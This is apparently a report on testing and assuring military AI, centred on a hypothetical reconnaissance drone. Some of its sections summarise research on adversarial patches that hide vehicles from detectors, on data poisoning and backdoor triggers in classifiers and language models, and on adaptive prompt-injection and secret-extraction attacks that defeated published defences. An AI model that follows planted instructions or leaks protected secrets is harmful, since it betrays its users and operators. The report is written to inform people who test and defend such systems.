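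Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Britain and China are parties, but the United States and India are not. The American directive nevertheless requires legal reviews when a service buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The counter-drone memorandum of 2026 sets a target of completing these reviews within about ten days of receiving the necessary information.

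Article 36 does not define how much a weapon must change before it counts as new. The International Committee of the Red Cross's guide to Article 36 reviews recommends a new review when a modification alters a weapon's function or when a state modifies a weapon that has already passed. A new missile warhead plainly qualifies. Retraining a target classifier is a less clear case, because the weapon keeps its stated function but may attack a different set of objects. Lawyers cannot tell from the design documents whether the retrained model still distinguishes an ambulance from an armoured car in the places where troops will use it. To find out, they need testers to repeat the earlier comparison and try to make the new version fail.

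## What calculation shows about test gaps and staged development

Official rules mostly leave programmes to decide how many tests are enough and which results an update makes obsolete. Calculation can help with both decisions by showing what follows from an assumption, such as a 90% success rate, but only measurement can show whether the assumption is true.

The claim that gaps in early testing make errors compound especially needs this treatment, because people use "errors compound" for four different mechanisms.

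| Mechanism | Example in the drone | What arithmetic can settle | What needs evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propagation | The tracker follows an ambulance that the classifier labelled as an armoured car | How often the whole chain succeeds | Each function's success rate, and how far their errors coincide |
| Accumulation | Each increment adds faults while some old ones remain | How many faults are left after several increments | How many faults each increment adds and how many testing removes |
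| Feedback | Engineers train the tracker on wrong labels, and operators learn to trust them | How fast the effect grows at a given strength | Whether the feedback occurs, and how strong it is |
| Rising repair cost | Fixing the detector means retraining the tracker and the operators | Whether an early test pays for itself | What the repair costs early and late |

Strictly speaking, only feedback and rising repair costs are compounding, because they increase the effect of a single error or the cost of repairing it.

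### The drone as a chain

Suppose the reconnaissance drone detects 95% of vehicles, classifies 90% correctly, tracks 95% and correctly displays 98% to the operator. If the successes are independent, the whole chain succeeds 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.796 of the time, or about 80%. The system therefore fails about one time in five, even though each function works at least 90% of the time.

Suppose nobody tested the classifier over snow, where its success rate is only 70%. The chain's success rate there falls to about 62%. The classifier loses 20 percentage points and the chain about 18, so the error passes through the chain without growing. Testers could easily miss this drop in an average. If one mission in ten takes place over snow, the overall success rate falls only from 79.6% to 77.8%, which is within the random variation of a 300-flight trial.

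Errors are rarely independent. A vehicle half hidden by trees, for example, is hard both to detect and to classify. If all four functions fail on the same difficult vehicles, the chain succeeds as often as its weakest function, 90% of the time. If no two functions fail on the same vehicle, the failure rates add up to 22% and the chain succeeds 78% of the time. Over snow, these limits are 70% and 58%. Testers can replace these estimates by measuring each function on the vehicles that the previous function handled correctly. Multiplying those rates gives the chain's exact success rate however the errors are related, which is a good reason to test the whole chain and not only its parts.

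When components tend to fail on the same inputs, a chain that needs all of them to work fails less often, but a backup becomes less useful. Suppose two classifiers each fail on 30% of vehicles over snow. If their errors are independent, both fail on only 9%. If both were trained on the same desert pictures and fail on the same vehicles, both fail on 30%, so the second classifier adds nothing.

### When a test gap grows

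Feedback can compound the snow problem. Suppose engineers use the classifier's labels to train the tracker, whose success rate over snow then falls from 0.95 to 0.80. Suppose also that operators have come to trust the labels, so the success rate of the last step falls from 0.98 to 0.90. The chain then succeeds about 48% of the time over snow, so the same test gap lowers its success rate by 32 percentage points instead of 18.

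The two lower rates are invented, so this example shows only what feedback could do. To measure its effect, researchers would have to compare trackers trained on correct and flawed labels, and operators with and without months of experience on the system. Feedback can also reduce errors, for example if operators correct wrong labels and engineers train the next model on the corrections.

Accumulation depends on how many faults testers remove between increments. Suppose each of the drone's four increments adds eight faults, and each round of testing removes half of the faults present. If the team tests after every increment, an average of 7.5 faults remain at the end. If it builds all four functions at once and tests them once, 16 remain. The staged programme does better in this example because it includes more testing. If the team builds everything at once and then tests it four times, only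 two faults remain.

Four rounds on the complete drone would cost more than four rounds on a growing one, and users would wait longer for a working version. Faults may also be easier to find when only one function is new. The staged programme would leave as few faults as the four late rounds if its testers removed about 80% of the faults each time instead of half. If they still removed only half, but each increment after the first also broke two things that used to work, the staged programme would finish with about nine faults. Laboratory experiments on updates can show how often new training damages old functions.

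If weaknesses take longer to repair later in development, that affects when to run adversarial tests. Suppose a weakness in the detector takes one week to fix before other functions depend on it, and eight weeks afterwards. An early attack exercise with a one in ten chance of finding the weakness saves an average of 0.7 weeks of repair, or three and a half working days. On repair time alone, the exercise is worth running if it takes less time than that. If there is an even chance that the team will replace the detector anyway, the expected saving falls to under two working days. This calculation leaves out the harm a fault could do in the field, which may matter far more than repair time. The eightfold difference in repair time is also an assumption, which would need to be checked against programme records.

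### What a run of tests without failures proves

If a system fails with probability p, the chance that it completes n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. Testers can calculate the failure rate at which this chance falls to a low threshold, usually 5%. That rate is about 1% for 300 trials and about 5% for 60, or roughly three divided by the number of trials.

The "95% confidence" attached to these bounds means that a system with a failure rate of 1% or more would have at most about a 5% chance of passing all 300 trials. The probability that this drone fails less than 1% of the time is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what testers knew beforehand.

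Stricter targets require many more trials. Bounding the error rate at one in a thousand takes about 2,995 trials without an error, according to *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), and a bound of one in a billion takes about three billion, according to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026). Even a few failures considerably increase the number of trials needed. Showing at 90% confidence that a system fails no more than 5% of the time takes at least 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three, according to *CORE-RL* (2026). A near-perfect score on a short test may therefore not justify approval, as *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) concluded for AI systems that land vehicles in simulation.

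These bounds hold only for independent trials. If the frames from each flight succeed or fail together, 300 video frames from ten flights are closer to ten trials than to 300, and ten successes only limit the failure rate to about 26%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation between failures can make reliability claims dangerously optimistic.

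Each condition also needs its own trials. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which concerns laser-based object detection in cars, applies the minimum separately to every condition testers want to make a claim about. Three hundred successes over sand would therefore not support a claim about snow. Overall confidence also falls when testers combine separate claims. If they want 95% confidence that all four of the drone's functions meet a 1% limit, the simplest method requires about 437 trials without a failure for each function, compared with 299 for one function alone. Even if every function meets that limit, the chain of four could still fail up to 4% of the time.

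Developers may also have adjusted a system until it passed the test. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) accounts for this possibility in its method, and the Pentagon guards against it with an independent test set that developers never see. Poor records can also mislead testers. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) showed that logs which count failures without recording their type can support over-optimistic conclusions, even when analysts try to be cautious. A drone's log should therefore record whether an ambulance was labelled as an armoured car or the reverse.

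### When evidence carries over to the next increment

Staged development reduces testing only if some results from one increment remain valid for the next. Test results describe a particular configuration and environment, sampled in a particular way. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) sensibly argues that not all earlier claims lapse when a system enters service, but that none renews automatically.

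If engineers add a tracker to the drone without changing the detector's model, camera or processor, the detector's test results should still hold on the same terrain. Testers need to confirm that the tracker does not slow the detector down or change its input. If the engineers retrain a network that the tracker and detector share, the old results apply only to the previous detector. They are still useful as a baseline, but they are not enough on their own to support a claim about the new detector.

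Many changes fall between these cases, because engineers have good reason to think the new version is no worse but cannot be certain. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated the effect of this uncertainty, using driverless cars as the example. They used Bayesian methods, which start from a stated degree of belief and revise it as results arrive, and made the least favourable assumptions compatible with the starting belief.

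Their target was 95% confidence that a car caused no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Standard statistics required 275 million miles without a fatality. Assessors who were already 90% confident that the car was a hundred times safer than a human driver needed only 69 million, while those who were 10% confident needed 476 million. Sound evidence about a design can therefore replace a great deal of driving. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from a simple safety system, separate from the learned model, that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

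They then supposed that version A had completed its 69 million miles and asked how far version B would have to drive:

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles B needs without a fatality |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

At 80% confidence, B needs more miles than A did, despite A's good record. This is because the calculation for A starts from strong evidence about its design, whereas the one for B starts only from the weaker belief that B is no worse than A. The same mathematics applies to an unchanged car that moves to a new city, and therefore to a drone that moves from desert to snow.

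A drone needs far fewer trials than a car needs miles, because its reliability target is less strict. But an army, like a car developer, needs strong grounds for believing that a retrained model is no worse before it reuses the old model's test results. Regression tests can help provide those grounds. The army is unlikely to be able to afford to repeat every test before every update, as *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues for road tests of cars.

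Limited releases can also build confidence. Salako and Muhammad describe "confidence bootstrapping", in which an operator starts with limited use of a system and expands it as evidence of safe operation grows. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) reports the argument that this practice is inevitable, because claims made before deployment have a real chance of being wrong.

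After 300 trials without a failure, the drone's true failure rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a unit that made 20 flights would have an 18% chance of at least one failure, and an army that made 500 would have a 99% chance. But 20 more successful flights would lower the upper bound on the failure rate only from 0.99% to 0.93%. A brief trial with one unit is therefore much more useful for limiting harm than for proving reliability.

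Programmes can use the assurance case, which consists of claims, evidence and an argument linking them, to track which results still count. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), several of whom work in the Pentagon's chief AI office, apply it to military AI in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. They propose that programmes reassess a system at regular intervals, after major changes and when someone identifies an unexpected risk, and they list retraining as a common modification. For the drone, the claim might be that the classifier mistakes ambulances for armoured vehicles less than 1% of the time over desert in daylight. The evidence would be 300 independent trials, and the argument would explain why they represent the fielded drone. If the model were retrained, the claim and evidence would stay the same, but the argument would no longer hold because the trials tested the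 earlier model.

The framework does not set an acceptable failure rate or specify how large a "major" change is, so two programmes could follow it and do very different amounts of testing. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), written for the operational test office, describes Bayesian methods for combining results from contractor, developmental, live fire and operational tests. These methods can reduce the number of trials needed, but someone still has to justify treating a contractor's tests of an earlier model as evidence about the present one.

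### Reliability growth

Engineers have long used the formula N(t) = λt^β to describe how a system improves as they find and fix its faults. N(t) is the cumulative number of failures after t hours of testing. Failures become less frequent if β is below 1, stay equally frequent if it equals 1, and become more frequent if it is above 1.

With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6, the drone fails about six times in its first 100 hours and about 19 times in the next 900. The failure rate after t hours is λβt^(β−1), and its reciprocal, the mean time between failures, rises from about 26 hours at t = 100 to about 66 hours at t = 1,000. But progress slows. The team would need about 2,800 hours of testing to reach 100 hours between failures, and each further doubling would require between five and six times as much total testing.

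These values are realistic for ordinary equipment. *Power law (Duane) model*, a handbook page from the American standards institute NIST, gives typical industrial growth slopes of 0.3 to 0.6. The slope is 1 − β, so the drone's is 0.4. In one worked example from NIST, a system failed eight times in 1,500 hours and finished with an estimated 333 hours between failures. Defence engineers in more than one country use the method. SaRS's British *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems* contains equations of the same form, and GlobalSpec's *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2* describes a US Army version that can count launches or missions instead of hours.

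The formula describes a process of testing, analysing and fixing. If an army flies the drone for 1,000 hours and no one investigates the failures, there is no reason to expect its reliability to improve (β below 1). Fixes do not always work, either. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) points to earlier work showing that, after a repair, it is more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume that the system's reliability has not changed than to start counting again from zero.

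The formula fits learned models poorly because retraining can change a model's behaviour everywhere, whereas replacing a cracked bracket usually leaves the rest of an aircraft unchanged. Zhao and colleagues caution that a record of improvement does not mean every update is an improvement. If the latest update made the system much worse, a forecast based on the trend would not reveal it until the next failure. A growth curve can help a programme plan its testing, but it is weak evidence that the newest model is safe to field.

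### How an opponent changes the sum

An enemy chooses difficult conditions, but the calculations so far have treated them as random. If an enemy can try 100 kinds of netting, paint and decoy, each with an independent 1% chance of defeating the classifier, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

A drone that met these disguises at random would fail about 1% of the time. But an opponent who finds one that works can put it on every truck, and the failure rate against those trucks could approach 100% until the army notices and fixes the problem. The average failure rate, which most tests measure, is a poor guide to this risk.

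A successful defence against a red team is also weaker evidence of security than it seems. If 300 independent attacks all fail, the success rate of such attacks is probably below 1%. But if the rate were 1%, an opponent who made another 300 attempts of the same kind would have about a 95% chance of at least one success.

The result depends heavily on the disguises succeeding or failing independently. If the 100 disguises are variations on ten ideas, and the variations on each idea succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one works falls from 63% to about 10%. An opponent also has to learn which disguise worked. That is difficult if the drone's operator gives no sign of having been fooled, and much easier if the opponent has captured a drone or copied its model.

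Targeted tests can save work as well as reveal weaknesses. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a programming textbook, considers a fault that appears in 1% of test runs. After a supposed fix, a programmer needs 458 runs without a failure to be 99% confident that the fix has improved anything. If a better test makes the fault appear in 30% of runs, 13 runs without a failure are enough. By the same arithmetic, if a red team finds a pattern that fools the classifier 30% of the time, engineers can check each attempted repair with 13 trials. Thirteen successes would show only some improvement against that pattern, and the classifier might still be vulnerable to others.

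This is a strong argument for the importance of adversarial testing, but it does not settle when testing should start.

### AI agents and the limits of these calculations

All these calculations require testers to count comparable trials of a system that doesn't change during testing. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents make this requirement and several others harder to meet. The paper appeared in August 2026, two months after the Pentagon announced its Agent Network and promised "rigorous testing".

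The researchers screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO sources, and extracted 240 testing practices. They counted a practice if the document made clear what was examined, when, and against what criterion. They then worked out which assumptions about the system under test the practices depend on, and found eight that hold less well for agents.

| What testers assume | How an agent may weaken it |
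|---|---|
| They can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | Two "unit reassignments" look alike, but one leaves the main attack unprotected |
| They can specify the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which sensors and databases to consult |
| Connected tools and platforms stay the same | An ally's system joins the network after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent and come from a stable process | Each step shapes the next, so small early differences spread |
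| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | The agent's memory alters its behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders priorities, perhaps because it misread the commander's intent |
| Tests of the parts predict the whole | Several agents produce sound plans that rely on different timetables |
| An operator can supervise the system | Proposals arrive so quickly that approval becomes routine |

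In the assurance case, the argument connecting the test results to the claim no longer holds, even though the results may be accurate and the claim clear. The zero-failure bound depends on independent trials, so 300 runs of an agent that remembers earlier runs may count as far fewer than 300. Staged development depends just as much on the assumption that results stay valid until a declared change. If the agent's memory changes its behaviour between increments, the next increment does not start from the system that testers approved.

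Agents can also complicate how errors spread. An agent that takes 20 steps and gets each one right 98% of the time completes the task only 67% of the time if the steps are independent. Richard and colleagues report that when one agent passes work to another, whether an error grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself. They cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The experiment shows that testing models separately can miss a danger that arises when they are combined, though it did not test a command system.

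Richard and colleagues find too little support for broad claims about a whole system, but they set out ten narrower claims that evidence might support as methods for testing agents mature. One is that an agent can be trusted for a limited role in stated conditions. Another is that software checks high-consequence actions against written rules before they happen. Two others are that testers can recognise an unsafe plan from the steps taken, even when the final answer looks acceptable, and that they can distinguish a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation between runs. The remaining claims concern finding the cause of a change, correcting stored information in time, and tracing failures through groups of agents. None of the ten covers human supervision, which Richard and colleagues leave for later research.

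They also favour staged fielding, arguing that some evidence can come only from use. Officials would keep reconsidering the decision to field, and test results would have expiry conditions. This argument supports using stages to gather evidence, but it does not show that staged programmes produce more dependable agents.

The main weakness of the paper is that it reviews documents and reports no new trials. The figure of 240 reflects how widely the authors searched and does not measure how often agents failed. They inferred most of the strain on testing methods from the properties of agents and descriptions of the methods. They also interviewed a dozen experts they found through personal relationships. They acknowledge that secret programmes or informal practice may already fill some of the gaps. Many of the remedies they discuss have not been tried in command and control. The paper also excludes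 classical machine learning, so its findings do not directly cover the drone's detector and classifier.

An agent with a lasting memory can plainly differ from the one that testers examined, even if nobody has updated it, so the argument is convincing on that point. Experiments are needed to find out how much it differs and whether the difference matters. Testers could let an agent work for a month, then give it and a frozen copy of the original the same scenarios. If the two behaved alike, the old test results would still be useful for that agent in that role. Richard and colleagues suggest a similar comparison for systems in service.

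## Laboratory experiments on attacks and on software updates

The calculations in the previous section depend on rates such as how often a disguise fools a classifier or how often retraining breaks an old function. Laboratory experiments can measure these rates because researchers can change one thing and hold the rest constant. Most of the experiments below use civilian cars, commercial language models or simple games, so they are better evidence that a weakness exists than of how often it would matter to an armed force.

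### Printed patterns seen from the air

An adversarial patch is a pattern placed on or near an object to stop a model from recognising it. An algorithm adjusts the pattern step by step until the model fails. Researchers usually paste patches into photographs digitally. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, were among the first to print patches and film them from above.

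They retrained YOLOv3, a popular detector, to find cars in overhead images. They then put printed patches on the roofs of three cars, or in strips on the ground around them, and filmed the cars from a building at 40 metres and a drone at 60 metres. The detector gives each possible object a score between 0 and 1, and unpatched cars in their example images scored above 0.9. The patches cut the average score by 25% to 80%, depending on the car, the light and the placement.

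A car can still be detected after its score falls. If an operator sees every object that scores above 0.5, a car that starts at 0.9 stays on the screen after losing a quarter of its score but disappears after losing 80%. The video had more than 7,000 frames but showed three cars in two places, so it provides far fewer independent trials than frames.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports similar digital tests on the same type of detector. The tests measured the detector's average precision, which penalises both missed cars and false alarms.

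| Position of patch | Precision with no patch | With a random pattern | With an optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 56% | 20% | 6% |
| Around the car | 56% | 27% | 7% |
| On two sides of the car | 56% | 40% | 11% |

When the patch lay on the roof, a random pattern accounted for about 36 of the 50 percentage points of precision that the detector lost. Woo and Lee attribute the damage mainly to the optimised patterns, which is true of the detector's confidence scores but not of this loss of precision. An enemy might therefore get much of the benefit from a brightly patterned tarpaulin, without studying the model. Simulated weather also lowered precision considerably, to 34% with no patch.

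In both teams' digital tests, strips around the car reduced the detector's scores most. In Du and colleagues' outdoor tests, roof patches worked better, perhaps because a roof patch moves with the car, while strips on the ground have to line up with it. A red team that relied on digital tests could have printed the pattern that works less well outdoors. Woo and Lee also present outdoor results, but their figures are identical to Du and colleagues', which they cite, so the two papers contain only one outdoor experiment.

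### Newer models and a fairer comparison

In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) attacked eleven models in a simulated city. Some of the models were considerably newer than YOLOv3, which dates from 2018. The eleven included detectors, which draw a box around each vehicle, and segmentation models, which label every pixel. The attackers knew the inner workings of two of the models. They tested a two-metre roof decal on 2,534 views of three vehicles not used in designing it, and compared it with an ordinary decal of the same size. The failure rates below count only vehicles that the model found when there was no decal.

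| Model | Failures with an ordinary decal | Failures with an optimised, printable decal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101, segmentation, unknown to the attackers | 17% | 77% |
| SegFormer-B0, segmentation, known to the attackers | 0.1% | 13% |
| RetinaNet, detector, known to the attackers | 3.4% | 5.1% |
| YOLOv8n, detector, unknown to the attackers | 3.7% | 4.1% |

DeepLabv3-R101 was an outlier. The same decal caused failure rates of 2% to 19% in the other five segmentation models with fixed categories and barely affected the detectors. Without the ordinary decal for comparison, a tester might have reported that the attack defeated YOLOv8n 4.1% of the time, even though almost all of those failures would have happened with any object on the roof.

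These results look much milder than those of Du and colleagues, but the attackers faced a harder task. Du and colleagues designed each patch for one detector and one street or car park, using hundreds of pictures of that place. Shrestha and colleagues needed one decal to work on every vehicle, from many heights and angles, in colours their printer could reproduce. When they designed a separate printable decal for each of 24 images, every attack succeeded, while their general-purpose decal succeeded on 42% of the same images. An enemy rarely knows in advance what picture a drone will take, so demonstrations on single images exaggerate the threat.

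Distance also protected the model. Against SegFormer-B0, the decal succeeded 69% of the time when the camera was almost directly overhead at a height of 19 to 30 metres, but only 4% of the time between 50 and 63 metres. It never succeeded when viewed at more than 60 degrees from the vertical. As each pixel covers more ground, the camera blurs fine detail in the pattern. A reconnaissance drone flies higher than this but may carry a longer lens, so testers would learn more by recording how many pixels the pattern fills than by recording altitude alone.

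Shrestha and colleagues also printed decals and photographed them on die-cast model vehicles. None of the attacks succeeded, and the researchers put the upper limit on the success rate at 13.3%. At 95% confidence, that limit corresponds to only about 21 trials, so the test does not rule out the 12.1% success rate they had measured in simulation.

### What an attacker has to know

Du and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector. They considered this realistic if the detector came from published software or if the attacker had obtained a copy and figured out how it worked. An army could give an attacker this knowledge by building its drones on a public model or by losing drones over enemy territory.

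Some attacks also work on AI models the attacker has never seen. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes whole-vehicle camouflage that reduced precision by at least 47.1% on unfamiliar detectors. In a modest physical test, the researchers projected images onto models attached to a white board and photographed them with a smartphone. Camouflage that an army could apply in practice may work less well. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) found that practical patterns were easier to apply than unconstrained ones but less effective, although also changing the vehicle's shape could recover much of the lost effectiveness.

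Many "real-world" tests use toy-sized vehicles. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 scale cars. *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024) used 4,032 photographs of seven 1:12 cars, taken from 5 and 10 centimetres away, which is equivalent to 0.6 and 1.2 metres from a full-size car. A scale model can reproduce the geometry of a distant view if the camera is far enough away, but not the haze, vibration and mud that affect a drone's picture.

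In a 2022 RAND study, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues examined attacks meant to hide objects from military AI. They judged many of these attacks infeasible in operations because the attacker would need too much knowledge or an impractical way of delivering the attack. They considered established methods that do not target AI specifically to be more practical and more effective. Woo and Lee's results with random patterns are consistent with this, and they give a red team good reason to start with netting and paint before hiring a specialist in optimised patches.

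Most of these experiments used ordinary colour images, whereas a military system may combine colour video with infrared or radar. RAND's report concluded that combining different sensors, sampling rates and resolutions can reduce the risk, since a printed colour pattern may not look unusual in infrared. But researchers have begun to attack combined systems too, including detectors that use visible and infrared images together, as in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026). An army that relies on a second sensor would have to test whether one disguise can defeat both.

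*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) notes that ordinary cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of the Air Force study described earlier, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. It still recommends that testers attack the AI component, because they cannot try every possible route into the system.

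### Corrupted training data

In a typical data-poisoning experiment, researchers train a model on data that include an attacker's examples, then compare its performance on inputs with and without a hidden trigger. In *BadNets*, an early experiment published in 2017, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a classifier of American road signs to label stop signs as speed-limit signs when a small sticker was present. The classifier still performed well on signs without the sticker, so a standard accuracy test would not have exposed the fault.

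They then retrained the network for a different task. The trigger survived, and accuracy fell by an average of 25% when it appeared. This is a clear laboratory example of how a fault in one increment of a programme can pass into the next. Testing on the Pentagon's independent test set would not reveal such a fault either, unless the set happened to include the trigger.

In 2025 Souly, Rando and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a trigger in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so more clean data offered little protection. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish. Planting a subtler behaviour, such as favouring one side's account of a battle, might take more documents, and later safety training might remove it.

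### Misleading text and attackers who adapt

A language model that reads emails, web pages or intelligence reports may treat a sentence inside them as an instruction. Planting such text is called prompt injection. A user's attempt to get round a model's restrictions is called a jailbreak. Developers commonly test their defences against both with a fixed list of known attacks.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences. In the original evaluations, most of these defences had attack success rates near zero. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues designed attacks for each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and an online competition with more than 500 people. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

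Two defences against prompt injection worked far better against fixed attacks than against attacks that adapted. One defence marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay extra attention to it, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. In simulated office tasks, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. An automated attacker that revised its wording after each attempt succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences, and human competitors produced hundreds of successful attacks.

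The experiment is a limited guide to military risk. Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could fail, not how hard it would be to make them fail. As with disguised trucks, an enemy who never sees how the model responds would find it much harder to adapt than one with a copy to practise on.

Newer models still have this weakness. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets over hundreds of rounds, revising its strategy between them. It made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defenses, and every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all disclosed every secret with their default safeguards on. Gemini and GPT-5.4 did so within ten rounds, and Claude took longer.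 These are not the newest models, and their successors may resist for longer.

One defence, ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user received it, let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. If the attacks had been independent trials, the true failure rate would probably be below 0.02%, but they were not independent, because the attacker learned from each attempt. The task also suited this defence, because the programmers knew exactly what the code had to block. In a targeting system, similar code could block any proposal to attack a site on a protected list, but it could not recognise a plausible proposal to attack the wrong building elsewhere.

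Research on image recognition followed the same course years earlier. Nasr and colleagues write that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences, and that researchers also broke defences against poisoned data. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared 11 defences against patches and included adaptive attacks, but it did not cover attacks printed on clothes or cars, which it left for later work.

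An attack may also fail because of a fault in the test, not because the model's design makes it robust. When Shrestha and colleagues first attacked UPerNet-Swin-T, one of their segmentation models, they succeeded only 0.5% of the time, little better than with an ordinary decal. They checked the attack software and found that its search was getting worse instead of better. After they repaired it, the success rate rose to 5.9%.

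A single adversarial test therefore reveals little unless the testers report how hard they tried, what they knew and whether they could adapt their attacks. A fixed list of attacks is a good regression test for whether an update has reopened a known vulnerability, but it is poor evidence that no others exist. If engineers add a defence after a red-team exercise, the red team needs time to devise attacks against that defence as well as repeat the original ones.

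This supports early adversarial testing of the parts of a system that will last. A team that learns early that a model cannot reliably ignore hostile text can add a filter or a human check before other functions depend on the model. Nasr and colleagues did not measure what early testing saves, so the experiments do not show how much of a programme's testing should come early.

### What DARPA's GARD programme produced

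The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, recognised the problem of narrow defences several years before the language-model experiments. When it announced the programme *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* (GARD), DARPA (2019) criticised existing defences for protecting only against specific attacks chosen in advance. The call for proposals, of the same name, asked researchers for theory, new defensive algorithms and better methods of evaluation.

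The programme's most visible products are testing tools. As DARPA's *GARD* describes them, they include:

- Armory, a virtual platform on which researchers can run repeatable tests of defences in set scenarios.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, or ART, a software library for attacking and defending models.
- APRICOT, a collection of data for studying how well printed patches work against detectors in the real world.
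- A self-study collection from Google Research, with "test dummies" that represent common approaches to defence.

Researchers started ART outside the GARD programme, which later paid to extend it. According to DARPA (2021), it covers evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference, in which an attacker deduces something about the training data. The first three are also on Manual 5000.101's list of attacks. A test team can therefore start testing for those three with free software, although running a library's standard attacks is a fixed test, and adaptive attackers defeat such tests.

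In March 2024 Matt Turek of DARPA said that the GARD programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's chief AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Budget documents quoted in the article described current defences as brittle, partly because of weak testing. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending.

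DARPA's public summary of GARD gives no figures for how much the defences improved a model's performance under attack. The programme gave military testers better tools, but its published results do not show that any fielded system became harder to fool. The tools also cannot replace people who invent attacks. In the experiments by Nasr and colleagues, human competitors succeeded in every scenario they tried, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

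### When a more accurate model makes the team worse

A model that has passed a test can still fail because of an attack or a later software update. Developers often judge an update by the model's overall accuracy, which can hide new mistakes on cases the earlier version handled correctly.

Suppose the drone's old classifier mislabels 100 of 1,000 test vehicles and the updated one mislabels 70, raising accuracy from 90% to 93%. But if the old classifier labelled 40 of those 70 correctly, more than half of the updated classifier's mistakes are new. Operators who had learned to catch all 100 old mistakes would face 40 they did not expect.

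*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) tested this effect on people. In its game, an AI adviser recommended a label for an object and was initially right 80% of the time. The player could accept the recommendation or pay to work out the correct answer. The adviser erred in a pattern, such as always mislabelling blue squares, so players could learn when to distrust it.

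The researchers then updated the adviser. Some players received a compatible update, which removed some mistakes without adding any. For example, the adviser might now be wrong only about small blue squares. Others received an incompatible update, which improved accuracy but introduced new mistakes. The compatible updates improved the joint performance of player and adviser, while the incompatible ones reduced it despite the gain in accuracy.

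The game made the adviser's weaknesses unusually easy to learn. A drone's mistakes may depend on a combination of shadow, angle and background that no operator could describe. If operators never learned where the old model failed, an incompatible update would disrupt them less, but they would also have caught fewer of its mistakes before the update. The experiment shows that a model can become more accurate while the team using it performs worse. Researchers have not yet measured how often this happens in military units.

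Developers can train a new model to preserve the old one's correct answers, but this usually reduces its accuracy. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) tailored the training to individual users, which improved the trade-off by around 20% on average and by up to 300% for certain users. This approach may suit a personal assistant, but an army that gave every operator a different model would have to test them all.

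Language models can change in the same uneven way. In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy in telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while the older GPT-3.5 improved at the same task. Both models have since been replaced, but the comparison showed that a product can become much worse at a task within three months without a change of name.

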